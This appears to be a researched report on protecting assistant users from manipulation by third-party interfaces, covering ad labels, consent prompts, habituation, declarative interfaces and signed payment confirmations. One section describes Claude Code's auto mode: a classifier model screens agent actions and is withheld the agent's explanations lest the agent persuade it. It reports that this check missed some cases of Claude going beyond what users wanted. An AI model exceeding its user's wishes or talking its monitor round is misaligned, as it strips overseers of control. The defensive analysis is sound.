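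A company can also write the descriptions. Much of the persuasive models' writing appeared in short texts on the book cards, and a hotel company could use the same method, praising one hotel warmly and giving only the address of the next. Its text might persuade less because it can't respond to everything the user says in the chat, or it might work just as well if the user thinks the assistant wrote it. The experiment had no group that could show which is true.

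Participants in the study chose among books that cost $10 or less and didn't pay for them, so someone spending 300 euros on a room might be more careful. On the other hand, the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. A real advertiser would try to match them to the reader, which might make the ads more persuasive.

### Disclosing what a message is for

The best evidence that disclosure can work comes from politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a card and a banner that identified the chatbot as AI. For a third group, the card also explained that the chatbot had instructions to covertly change their opinion, and quoted those instructions.

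Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label. When people knew the chatbot's purpose and instructions, it rose by only 6.3. The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. People hadn't overlooked the label, since 97.8% remembered it.

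A "Sponsored" label gives a user more information than an "AI-generated" label, but it leaves out what the sponsor paid for. A fuller disclosure on a hotel card might read "HotelFinder earns more if you book this hotel, so it comes first", which would give the user a reason to be careful about the order.

The card may not halve the effect of a sales pitch too. Participants had to keep it on screen for at least ten seconds, which few booking services would accept, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such messages. The card disclosed the purpose, the method and the secrecy together, so we can't tell which part mattered. The book buyers had also received a warning that the chatbot would promote certain titles, with no clear effect. That warning was less detailed, but this may not explain the difference in results, because the two studies also measured different things.

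A more specific warning doesn't always change people's decisions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people without the banner did, and thought it less objective. But they were about as sure that they had been right, and no more willing to repair the relationship. The study can't exclude a small benefit, but Ibrahim and colleagues caution that such warnings may give "a false sense of protection". A host that only surveyed users about a label could also overestimate how well it protects them, because users might report being more sceptical but still book the same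 hotels.

### Warnings at the moment of steering

In the trip-planning experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, some participants had a tool called AI Watchdog, which appeared as an animated dog beside the chat. A separate model read each exchange, and when it detected a manipulative message, the dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to think again.

| Protection | Followed the manipulative recommendations |
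|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, which users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no protection. In one choice, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible warnings.

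The researchers expected the written reply to make the warnings more effective, but they detected no extra benefit. The two types of warning didn't differ significantly, so the result doesn't show that writing made people easier to steer. Full-page browser warnings seem to work partly by blocking the task, but blocking this chat until the user replied had no clear benefit.

None of these protections detectably increased how often people flagged manipulative messages, and people who saw the dismissible warnings did not report more awareness of manipulation afterwards. A timely warning may still change what people do, even if they can't say what the trick was. Hosts therefore have reason to measure users' choices as well as whether they can identify manipulation.

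With only 30 people in each group, the study is too small to give a good estimate of the benefit. The manipulation also followed a script, with each attempt at a fixed point and a decision straight after it, whereas a real assistant might steer someone gradually over an hour. Participants didn't have to pay for the worse hotel, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own money.

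Without a comparison with neutral recommendations, it is also unclear whether the warned group became better at resisting manipulation or just less willing to take any advice. The difference matters because the tool disagreed with the script on about a fifth of the chatbot's messages, more often by raising a false alarm than by missing a manipulative message. The tool also read only the text of the chat, so a version for third-party views would have to inspect the card too in order to warn about a ticked breakfast box.

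### Why labels are still worth having

Fairness is a good reason to label paid content even if the label changes few decisions. A user who books a sponsored hotel despite the label knows that the company had a financial reason to recommend it, and she can decide how much that matters. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people, 64.6% of whom considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable. It concludes that users will tolerate them only if the disclosure is clear, although a survey this small is weak evidence about users in general.

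Labels also help the people who pay attention to them. In the book experiment, participants who saw labels and noticed bias named the right books 87% of the time. Among a billion users, even a small minority who can recognise paid content is a lot of people, and some of them will report missing or incorrect labels.

A labelling rule also makes audits easier. If a host requires companies to label every paid placement, an auditor can compare the labels with the company's commission records, and a missing label breaks the rule even if it changed no one's choice. Without such a rule, the auditor would have to show that a heading such as "Best match" misled people. A guest who complains about an expensive room could also point to a missing label without having to show that it misled her, if the host kept a record of the card she saw.

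Disclosure may also discourage companies from using manipulative methods. In the political experiment, people who knew the chatbot's purpose found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. A hotel company that had to explain its ranking plainly might prefer a ranking it could defend.

### Why hosts should not rely on labels

The evidence on decisions doesn't justify a host in considering the problem solved once it has added a label, or in blaming users who ignore the label. The host also depends on the hotel company to report which placements are paid, because it can see the order of the hotels but not the contracts behind it. A dishonest company could leave out the label, and users used to seeing "Sponsored" on paid results might then trust its card more.

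Companies can also use the label as a selling point. In the book experiment, some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A hotel company could do the same with a phrase such as "Selected partner", which sounds like an award.

If a host places ads where users prefer them, fewer users may read the "Sponsored" labels. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments for *LLMAdBench* on the position of ads in chatbot answers, with and without a "Sponsored" marker. People generally preferred the less noticeable positions, and the marker shifted their preference towards the end of the answer. These were opinions about sample answers, and the study didn't record what anyone bought.

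Hosts also can't safely rely on a language model to test such designs. Ai and colleagues had eight leading models make the same comparisons, and even the most stable ones changed about a quarter of their answers when the two versions swapped places.

Changing how the assistant presents the options may work better than labelling them. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested models whose instructions hinted that they should favour a sponsored flight costing about twice as much. When the user's message first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on average across ten open models. The experiment involved no human users, and a table about hotels would be only as good as the data the hotel company supplied. Still, a table puts the 145-euro room next to the 120-euro one, so the user can see the price difference without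 working out what "Sponsored" implies.

### When the warning steers the user

A tool that warns users about manipulation also influences their choices. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such a tool "a second layer of persuasion". Their dismissible warnings changed decisions without making people more aware of manipulation, so they point out that a company could use similar warnings to steer users for its own benefit.

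A host may well have such interests. If it sold advertising, it could warn users about HotelFinder's "only two rooms left" and stay silent about a hotel that had paid the host. Even an honest host could cause harm, because a false alarm could make an honest hotel lose a booking without ever finding out why.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore call for independent audits of the monitor as well as the chatbot. They also want the monitor to run on the user's device, because it has to read every message and could learn which people are easiest to steer. Their prototype ran on a server they controlled, so they haven't yet shown that a local version would work as well. Local processing would protect the user's privacy, but it wouldn't remove a bias the developer had built into the warnings.

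A host that stays silent also influences the user's decision, because it leaves the hotel company's pitch unanswered. The host can make its warnings less risky by stating facts the user can check. She can quickly confirm that a hotel "costs 25 euros more than the next one and has lower ratings", but if the host says only that a card "may be manipulative", she has to trust it. The hotel company can also dispute the more specific warning if the host has made a mistake.

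## Why consent prompts stop protecting people

Unlike a label or warning, which only informs the user, a consent prompt asks her for a decision that the host then acts on. Assistants show these prompts when she connects a server, before the model runs a tool and, in some hosts, before a view acts on her behalf.

A consent prompt protects a user only if her answer reflects what she wants. Researchers have studied two reasons it might not. The prompt's design can lead her to an answer she doesn't want, or she may have seen so many prompts that she approves this one without reading it. Fairer buttons help with the design problem but do little to make users read the prompt.

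### Cookie banners and the answers they produce

European law requires websites to get visitors' consent before storing cookies they don't strictly need, such as those that track people for advertising. The resulting banners have given researchers millions of consent decisions to study.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the consent banner on a German shopping website for about four months. The 82,890 visitors didn't know about the experiment when the banner appeared. When the banner was a box at the bottom left of the screen, 37.1% of visitors responded to it, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom and 2.9% for a bar along the top. The box probably got more responses because it covered the text people had come to read. Position may matter less elsewhere. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy laws, a later study of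 mostly American users found no significant effect.

Ticking the boxes in advance made a much larger difference. Some visitors saw a banner with a box for each purpose, such as analytics or marketing. Among those who accepted or refused everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. Utz and colleagues found corresponding rates of 98.84% and 5.59% in records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other websites. The German site assigned its banners in rotation, so the two groups of visitors should have felt much the same about tracking. Most of their answers therefore matched the boxes' initial settings.

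A small follow-up survey suggests why. Of 61 respondents who had clicked on the banner, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them. Of 94 who described what would happen if they declined cookies, 28 expected to lose access to the site. Only a tiny share of visitors took the survey, so these proportions may not be typical. Still, someone booking a hotel room could easily have the same worry about refusing a request from the company finding her the room.

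#### A missing "Reject" button

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues tested what happens when refusing takes more work than accepting. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they normally visited. Removing "Reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on a later page. In 93.1% of cases, people never went past the first page.

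Listing purposes or companies on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points, but only 1.3% of answers accepted some and refused others. The extra detail seems to have made people warier without making their consent much more specific.

People ignored the pop-up 3.6 times as often when it left the page usable as when it blocked the page, but those who answered consented at the same rate either way. Forcing people to respond, as approval prompts in assistants usually do, gets more answers but not necessarily better ones.

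The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues think the average person would cope less well. They also examined banners on 680 popular British websites. About half had no "Reject all" button anywhere, 56.2% ticked optional boxes in advance, and only 11.8% met three minimal conditions based on European law.

Larger studies have since found effects in the same direction. Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, analysed more than 20 million responses to banners from one supplier. Over 60% of users refused when they could do so with one click, and about 90% accepted when refusing took more than one. Those banners differed by country, so differences between the people who saw them could explain part of the gap.

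In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly assigned six consent banner designs to 563 American users. Hiding "Reject all" behind another click cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points on websites the researchers asked people to visit, and by 9.4 points in a week of ordinary browsing. Acceptance rose by less, 8.3 and 5.4 points respectively, because some people closed the banner or chose individual settings instead. Changing the colour or order of the buttons changed acceptance by less than four points.

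When every option was visible, more than 60% of these Americans accepted all cookies, whereas most people in Jha and colleagues' data refused when refusing was easy. The populations differ, and Jha and colleagues had no record of people who ignored the banner, so neither figure can be taken as the true level of consent. But both studies show that an extra click changes how many people consent.

Farronato and colleagues also found that 52.2% of participants thought closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, although American websites normally treat closing it as acceptance. A user who closes an approval prompt in an assistant would probably also think she had said no, so a host that treated closing the prompt as permission would be acting against her wishes.

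### What repetition does to attention

A consent prompt with equally prominent buttons and no pre-ticked boxes still protects people only if they read it. People pay less attention to a prompt as it is repeated. This decline, called habituation, begins within a few viewings and is partly involuntary.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured how people's attention to security warnings falls as the warnings repeat. Fifteen people spent half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five consecutive days, looking at pictures of software, including 40 security warnings that each appeared four times a day. As the warnings repeated, activity fell in the parts of the brain that process vision. The participants' eyes also settled on fewer points, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make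 up for the decline.

Half the warnings looked different each time, with a red background, an added symbol, a shake or a zoom. People lost interest in these more slowly, probably because the brain compares each warning with its memory of earlier ones and pays less attention when they match.

Viewing 260 images a day in a scanner is unlike everyday use, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on phones. Participants installed apps and saw, on average, fewer than five permission warnings a day, yet they heeded the warnings substantially less by the end. The decline was much smaller for people whose warnings kept changing. These participants heeded warnings "20 percent more of the time", according to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a press release from the researchers' university.

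Some phone users never paid much attention to permission requests in the first place. Felt and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a lab. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation, and only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. A prompt that changes colour might get more people to look at it, but it wouldn't help them understand what the permission meant.

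#### Habits from other prompts

Users can also become habituated to a prompt they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had got used to a frequent, unimportant notification paid less attention to a single security warning afterwards. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and tiredness didn't explain it. A later paper with the same title (2025) reports three more experiments, two outside the laboratory. It concludes that the habit can carry over even when people consciously know the difference between a notification and a warning, and that making warnings look or work differently reduces the effect.

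This is a problem for assistants with a uniform design. If a request to spend 240 euros appears in the same box as a request to read the weather, the user may give it just as little attention.

Bad timing also makes prompts easier to ignore. Up to 90% of people disregard warnings that appear while they are typing, watching a video or uploading a file, according to Security Magazine's *People Disregard Security Warnings Because of Bad Timing* (2016), which reports on research done with Google Chrome engineers. An assistant's approval prompts nearly always appear in the middle of a task, because the task triggers them.

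#### Designs that slow the decline

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed immediately, according to Vance and colleagues' summary. In a follow-up the next year, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

The 2013 research also tested ways of drawing attention to the important part of a dialog. The most successful designs briefly prevented people from taking the risky action. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that such designs made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Each experiment took place in a single session, so the results don't show whether a short delay would still work after months of daily use. Adding a delay to each of 200 prompts a week would also give users a good reason to turn the prompts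 off.

#### Evidence against a simple decline

More prompts don't always lead to worse decisions. Farronato and colleagues showed some people a cookie banner at most every ten minutes and others at most every hour, and found no significant difference in what they chose. Perhaps both groups had stopped reading cookie banners years earlier, or perhaps even one banner every ten minutes was too few to affect their choices.

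Most people heeded the phishing warnings that Akhawe and Felt studied. But those warnings were rare and looked nothing like an ordinary message, whereas approval prompts in assistants have tended to be frequent, uniform and almost always about something harmless.

### Approvals to connect, to run and to act

A user rarely connects a server, so she has little chance to get used to that particular prompt. The prompt's design is a greater danger than habit. It may cover a whole set of tools she has never seen and put the details behind a link, which few people will open if they behave as they do with cookie banners. If the permissions are preselected and the way to refuse is a small grey "Not now", her approval is weak evidence that she wanted the company to have everything on the list.

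Prompts to approve tool calls fail mainly because they are repetitive. Booking a room in Lisbon might take separate calls to search, fetch the free rooms, hold the price and pay. If the host asks for approval each time, the user approves three harmless calls and then sees a payment prompt with the same layout and a different verb. By then she may approve it because it looks familiar, without reading what it does.

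Many prompts include a button such as "Always allow", which stops the prompts from reappearing. Deciding once can be better than deciding repeatedly. Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single choice in the browser would leave people better off than even the best cookie banner on each website, mostly because it would save time, and 62.4% of their participants preferred that kind of control. But a cookie setting covers much the same activity everywhere, while permission for a hotel tool could cover a free search today and a non-refundable booking next month. People who click "Always allow" because they are tired also lose the chance to notice their mistake at a later prompt.

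When a view requests an action, both failures can occur at once. If the host asks the user at all, the hotel company can't alter the prompt, but it controls what she sees just before it. Its card could read "Tap Allow to unlock your price", which would make the host's question look like one more step in the booking. The company also chooses when the request arrives and how many others come before it, so a dishonest company could ask for several harmless things first.

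A user who reads every word of an approval prompt can still approve the wrong action, because an AI agent may have written the prompt and misdescribed the action.

There appear to be no published figures on how often people approve server connections or actions by views. The best evidence on approvals in assistants comes from programmers.

### Anthropic's move to automatic checks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally prompted users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and attributes this to "approval fatigue". A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97%.

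A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one prompt in 500 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.8% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them before starting work, which is better evidence of how attentive they were. They may have rejected many of those plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger, but they were evidently reading the plans.

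Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

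The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without interruption. The drop during a session is consistent with research on habituation, although tiredness or a wish to finish could have caused part of it.

Meanwhile, users had been removing the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without an automatic check, there would therefore often have been no check at all. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the first announcement of the feature, says the change was also made because frequent prompts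 kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

In Claude Code's auto mode, simple actions such as reading files go ahead, and a separate model judges the riskier ones. That model receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic was concerned that the agent could persuade it to make a bad decision. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

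In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. In an early test, auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it.

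That weakness could be more serious with outside interfaces. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous, but a request to book a room for 145 euros looks the same whether the guest chose breakfast or overlooked a ticked box, and the check has no access to the card. Anthropic measured the 89% on coding commands, so it is weak evidence of how well such a check would protect her.

### What a filter could change: an invented example

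Simple arithmetic shows when replacing prompts with an automatic filter would help. The numbers in this example are invented, except those attributed to Anthropic.

Suppose an assistant shows a user 200 approval prompts a week, of which 0.4 on average are harmful, or one every two and a half weeks. She is used to the prompts and catches 20% of the harmful ones. She therefore approves the other 80%:

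0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 harmful actions a week, or about 17 a year.

Now the host adds a filter that lets most harmless actions through without asking her. It also wrongly passes 10% of the harmful ones, which she never sees:

0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 a week.

The remaining 0.36 still reach her as prompts. She now sees so few that she reads them, and catches 70%. She approves the other 30%:

0.36 × 0.3 = 0.108 a week.

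The total is 0.04 + 0.108 = 0.148 a week, or about eight a year. The filter has cut the harm by more than half, although it makes mistakes the user can't correct.

The result depends on several assumptions, and changing any one of them far enough reverses it.

| Changed assumption | Harmful actions a week, no filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.148 |
| She still catches only 20% when prompts are rare | 0.32 | 0.328 |
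| She already caught 70% when there were 200 prompts | 0.12 | 0.148 |
| The filter passes 80% of harmful actions | 0.32 | 0.344 |
| With fewer interruptions, the assistant attempts 2.5 times as many harmful actions | 0.32 | 0.370 |

The filter can be quite poor and still help, as long as the user becomes more attentive. If she does catch 70% of what reaches her, the filter could let through up to about 71% of harmful actions before she would be better off without it. Ordinary errors are unlikely to be that common, but an attacker who learned what the filter misses could get a larger share of his own requests through.

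The assumption about her attention is more doubtful. With a filter that passes 10%, she has to catch more than 22.2% of the harmful prompts she sees for the change to help. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. If the example used Anthropic's figures for the testers (13.6%) and the automatic check (89%), the break-even point would be about 15.3%, so 17% would be only a slight improvement. Making prompts rarer may therefore achieve little by itself. The 70% is more plausible if the remaining prompts look distinctive and have a good record of being right, like a browser's phishing warnings.

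A host could also block whatever the filter flags instead of asking the user about it. Then only the 0.04 it misses would get through, regardless of how closely she was paying attention. But the filter would sometimes block things she wanted. In Anthropic's early tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would be a little under one a week in this example. A blocked booking might not bother her much unless the last room had gone before she could try again.

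Asking the user to review everything an automatic filter passes would probably add little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, the filter missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of them.

The calculation also gives every harmful action equal weight. If the filter is worst at catching harmful payments, the 0.04 harmful actions it lets through could harm the user more than the 0.108 she approves by mistake. A host could reduce that risk by always asking her before money leaves her account, which for most people would mean only a few prompts a week.

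## Limiting what a third-party interface may display and ask

Asking the user before every payment protects her only if the question is accurate. If a hotel company creates the confirmation screen itself, it can show 240 euros and charge 310. A host can limit what third parties may display, and it can ask the most important questions itself.

### Five levels of control

The table lists a host's main options, starting with the most restrictive.

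| What the host allows | What a company can no longer do | What deception remains | What developers and users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Draw buttons, fields or imitation windows | False claims; requests to type a secret into the chat | Maps, photographs and quick comparison |
| Forms the host draws | Choose the layout or leave out the way to refuse | Misleading questions; ticked boxes | Anything beyond simple questions and answers |
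| Declarative interfaces | Run its own code or use unapproved components | Misleading labels, pictures and ordering | Unusual designs and features the host hasn't built |
| Sandboxed HTML | Read the chat page or draw outside the frame | Almost any imitation inside the frame | Very little |
| External web pages | Appear inside the conversation | Look-alike sites, which the host can't inspect | The link between the page and the conversation |

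None of the five prevents false wording. A server can use a sentence, a form, a card or a web page to claim that one room is left, and the host cannot determine from any display format how many there really are.

The strictest option also creates a safety risk. If a company can't show a field for a booking reference, the user has to type the reference into the chat. People who get used to answering companies there may also type in a card number when a dishonest server asks for one.

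### Interfaces built from the host's own components

With a declarative interface, the company sends a description of the interface and the host draws it. Slack and Microsoft Teams have handled outside apps in a similar way for years. A2UI ("Agent to UI"), which Google made public in December 2025, is a prominent declarative format for AI agents. According to its project page, version 0.9.1 is the production release and version 1.0 is a release candidate.

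The host keeps a catalogue of approved components, such as cards, buttons and text fields. To show three hotels, the server specifies which components to use, how they fit together, and the names and prices to put in them. The host draws the components with its own code and in its own style, and it rejects anything that isn't in the catalogue. When the user clicks "Book", the host sends the server the name of that action and the values attached to it.

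The company's code never runs on her screen, so it can't secretly record what she types. According to A2UI (2025), her entries normally stay with the host until she clicks a button, but version 1.0 also lets a form send an entry to the server earlier for checking. A component can open a web page only when she clicks the component.

But the company still chooses the words and what each button does. *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) describes interfaces that pass every technical check and still deceive people, such as a "View invoice" button that deletes an account or a payment form with an extra password field. Uddin and Hajira generated 4,000 artificial interfaces, a quarter of them malicious, and trained programs to tell the malicious ones from the harmless ones. The best program caught 148 of the 200 malicious interfaces in the test and wrongly flagged three of the 600 harmless ones. Buttons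 with misleading labels were the hardest to catch.

Uddin and Hajira designed both the attacks and the measurements for detecting them, so a real attacker's might be harder to detect. Still, a program can compare a button's label with its action fairly easily when the host receives both as data. With HTML, it would first have to work out what the company's code does.

Dark patterns are easy to build from approved components. A2UI's basic catalogue has a prominent "primary" button and a plainer "borderless" one, so a company could use the first for "Add insurance" and the second for "No thanks". The catalogue also includes images, and a program that checks labels would miss words inside them. The specification's sample contact form has the newsletter box already ticked. This is probably just convenient sample data, but the format allows it.

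Google's claims about A2UI can be too reassuring. Google Cloud states that a remote agent can't "steal credentials through a UI widget". This is reasonable if it means theft by hidden code, but an agent could collect a password without any hidden code by showing a text field labelled "ChatGPT password". Instructions for one of A2UI's drawing libraries, reproduced by pkgstats, warn developers that malicious agents could imitate legitimate interfaces for phishing.

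Approved components can make an imitation more convincing. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) says that output "always feels native to your app", so a false sign-in request would use the host's real buttons and typeface. The attribution label therefore matters more. In A2UI version 0.9, the server can suggest a name and icon for itself, but the software that coordinates the agents is responsible for setting or verifying them. Version 1.0 removes the theme settings that held these details and appears to leave attribution to the host.

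### The argument over open HTML

The best argument for HTML is that a catalogue contains only the components the host thought to include. The Model Context Protocol's guide gives examples that would be hard to build from standard parts, including maps that users can explore region by region, 3D viewers and live dashboards. A hotel guest might want to drag a circle around a hospital and see which rooms are within walking distance. If the catalogue has no such map, the hotel company has to wait for the host to build one, and a host with its own travel service might be slow to do so.

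A ban on HTML would also push companies towards external pages, where the host can't restrict links or tool calls. And if every company's card used the host's style, users would lose a clue that they were dealing with someone else.

Most bookings need only a list, a date picker and a few buttons, and for these, company-supplied HTML adds risk without much benefit. A host that draws the buttons itself can make "Yes" and "No" the same size whatever the company prefers, and it can uncheck every optional box before the user sees it. Preselected options and hidden refusals are among the dark patterns with the best evidence of an effect, so these controls would probably prevent more unwanted purchases than a label would. The host can also make its own components work well with screen readers, instead of relying on each company to do this in its HTML.

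A host can mix formats within one card. In a Google demonstration, a game of Pong runs as HTML inside a sandboxed frame while the host draws the score next to it from approved components. Similarly, a hotel company could supply its own map while the host draws the room list, the prices and the "Book" button. That seems better than using either format for the whole card, because a misleading map will usually harm a guest less than a misleading price.

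Google also describes the reverse arrangement, in which an HTML app contains its own copy of the A2UI software and draws the components inside its frame. This doesn't offer the same protection, because the company behind the app controls the whole card, even though the card may look as if the host assembled it.

### What you see is what you sign

The host has the most to gain from drawing the interface when the user agrees to pay. Engineers who work on digital signatures have a principle called "what you see is what you sign", which means that the data a person approves should be exactly the data she saw. In an assistant, the host would draw the confirmation in a trusted area, from the order that the payment system will process. The user's approval would then be valid only for that amount and recipient.

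European payment rules have required something close to this since 2019, under the name "dynamic linking". When a customer has to authenticate an online payment, her bank or other payment provider must tell her the amount and the payee. It then generates a code specific to both, which stops working if either changes. The rules allow exceptions, such as for some small payments and for later instalments of a fixed-price subscription.

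Secure Payment Confirmation, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), applies the principle in the browser. A shop asks the browser to confirm a payment, and the browser itself draws a box showing the payee, the amount and the card. The user confirms with a passkey, which signs these details, and her bank compares them with the payment the shop requested. The browser takes the payee's name from the shop, so the bank has to check the name too.

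Payments by AI agents raise a further problem, because the agent that assembles the order could make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. Google announced a protocol for such payments, AP2, in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out these steps for a purchase with the user present:

1. The merchant puts the order together and signs it.
2. The agent passes the order to a "Trusted Surface", an interface that shows it to the user. This interface must run on ordinary code, without a language model.
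3. The user approves the order and the payment. Her approval produces two signed records, called mandates, which are tied to a hash of the merchant's order. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the order.
4. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate before releasing them. The merchant checks that the hash matches the order it signed.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which works with AP2, requires the checkout mandate to contain the complete order and the merchant's authorisation. A merchant would therefore find it hard to claim later that the user had approved something else.

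AP2 lets one company fill several or all of these roles. If the hotel company ran the Trusted Surface, the user would have to trust it again. The mandates also record only the order, so they can't show that she saw a card falsely labeling the room as the last one.

AP2 has a second mode for purchases made while the user is away. She approves limits in advance, such as a hotel in Lisbon on certain dates for no more than 300 euros, and the agent signs the final order with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies can check that the order stays within the limits. But she doesn't see the order beforehand, so a room at 299 euros would pass even if the same room cost 240 elsewhere.

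ChatGPT already has its own payment sheet. According to OpenAI, the outside company's view shows the basket and sends ChatGPT a request to open the sheet, where ChatGPT displays the amount and the ways to pay. Once the user clicks the pay button, the view calls a tool on the company's server to complete the order. The company supplies the order details that ChatGPT displays, so the sheet can show the correct charge even if the company has inflated the price.

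Few companies can use Instant Checkout. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* describe it as a beta for selected marketplaces and require everyone else to send buyers to their own websites. The guidelines still limit commerce to physical goods, which would rule out booking a hotel room.

### One hotel room, bought twice

Suppose another host does allow hotel bookings. The user chooses the room at 120 euros a night for two nights, so she expects to pay 240 euros. HotelFinder, the company behind the card, wants to charge her more.

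In the first version, HotelFinder has her card number from an earlier stay, and its view in the chat has a "Pay €240" button. When she clicks it, the view calls a tool named "book room" on HotelFinder's server. The host may prompt her to approve the booking, and she agrees because she wants the room. The server then charges €310. The host passed on a valid message and may never have received the amount.

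In the second version, the button only opens the host's confirmation. HotelFinder's server sends the host an order that lists the room, the dates, the total, any repeat charges and the recipient. The host shows "Pay €240 once to HotelFinder" above the message box, where no view can draw. When she approves, the payment provider receives permission for one €240 payment to HotelFinder.

| What HotelFinder tries | Button inside the view | Confirmation drawn by the host |
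|---|---|---|
| The card shows 240 euros, but the order says 310 | Missed | The host shows 310, and she has to notice |
| The order says 240 euros, but HotelFinder charges 310 | Missed | The payment provider refuses the charge |
| The order includes a travel club at 15 euros a month | Missed | The host shows a repeat charge, and she has to notice |
| The order leaves the travel club out | Missed | The provider refuses the first monthly charge |
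| The order names an unfamiliar recipient | Missed | The host shows the name, which may mean nothing to her |
| HotelFinder changes the recipient after she approves | Missed | The payment provider refuses the charge |
| The card falsely says this is the last room | Missed | Missed |

"Missed" in the middle column means neither the host nor the user is likely to notice before the payment. Her bank might still catch a false price or recipient if it shows her the payment details and asks her to confirm them. The bank may not ask if HotelFinder charges a stored card under an earlier agreement.

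The payment provider's refusals are the most dependable part of the second version, because they work even if she isn't paying attention. When the order contains the higher price, the protection depends on her reading the confirmation, and research on labels and consent prompts suggests that many people wouldn't. The host could help by comparing the order with the search results it relayed earlier and showing a line such as "€70 more than the price in your search", which would be hard to misunderstand. If the difference came from a local tax, an honest company could explain that.

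Recurring charges need a separate field in the order. If HotelFinder can describe its travel club in free text, it may call the club "booking protection", and the host will display that phrase in its own typeface. OpenAI avoids this problem for now by forbidding plugins from starting new subscriptions.

The host's confirmation covers only payments made through the host. HotelFinder still has the card number from her earlier stay and could try to charge the card separately. A thief could also draw a copy of the payment box inside the view, with a field for a card number. So the host also has to limit what views can ask for.

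### Passwords and card numbers

OpenAI's guidelines forbid plugins from collecting passwords, login codes, payment card data or government identity numbers. This rule gives OpenAI grounds to reject or remove a plugin, but it doesn't technically prevent a view from displaying a field that asks for such data.

Since a thief can disguise a password field as an ordinary text field, checking what comes out of the view may work better than blocking the field. Payment card numbers contain a check digit, so a program can recognise most of them in messages that the host relays. The host could also test whether a message contains the user's own assistant password, without storing the password in readable form. A careful thief would get around these checks by scrambling the text first or sending it to an outside address that the server had declared, so they would mainly catch crude thieves and honest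 developers who had ignored the rule.

One of ChatGPT's technical limits, according to OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, is that a view can't use the browser's standard function for reading or writing the clipboard. Some scams put a harmful command on a person's clipboard and tell her to paste it into her computer. Without that function, a view would have to persuade her to copy the command herself.

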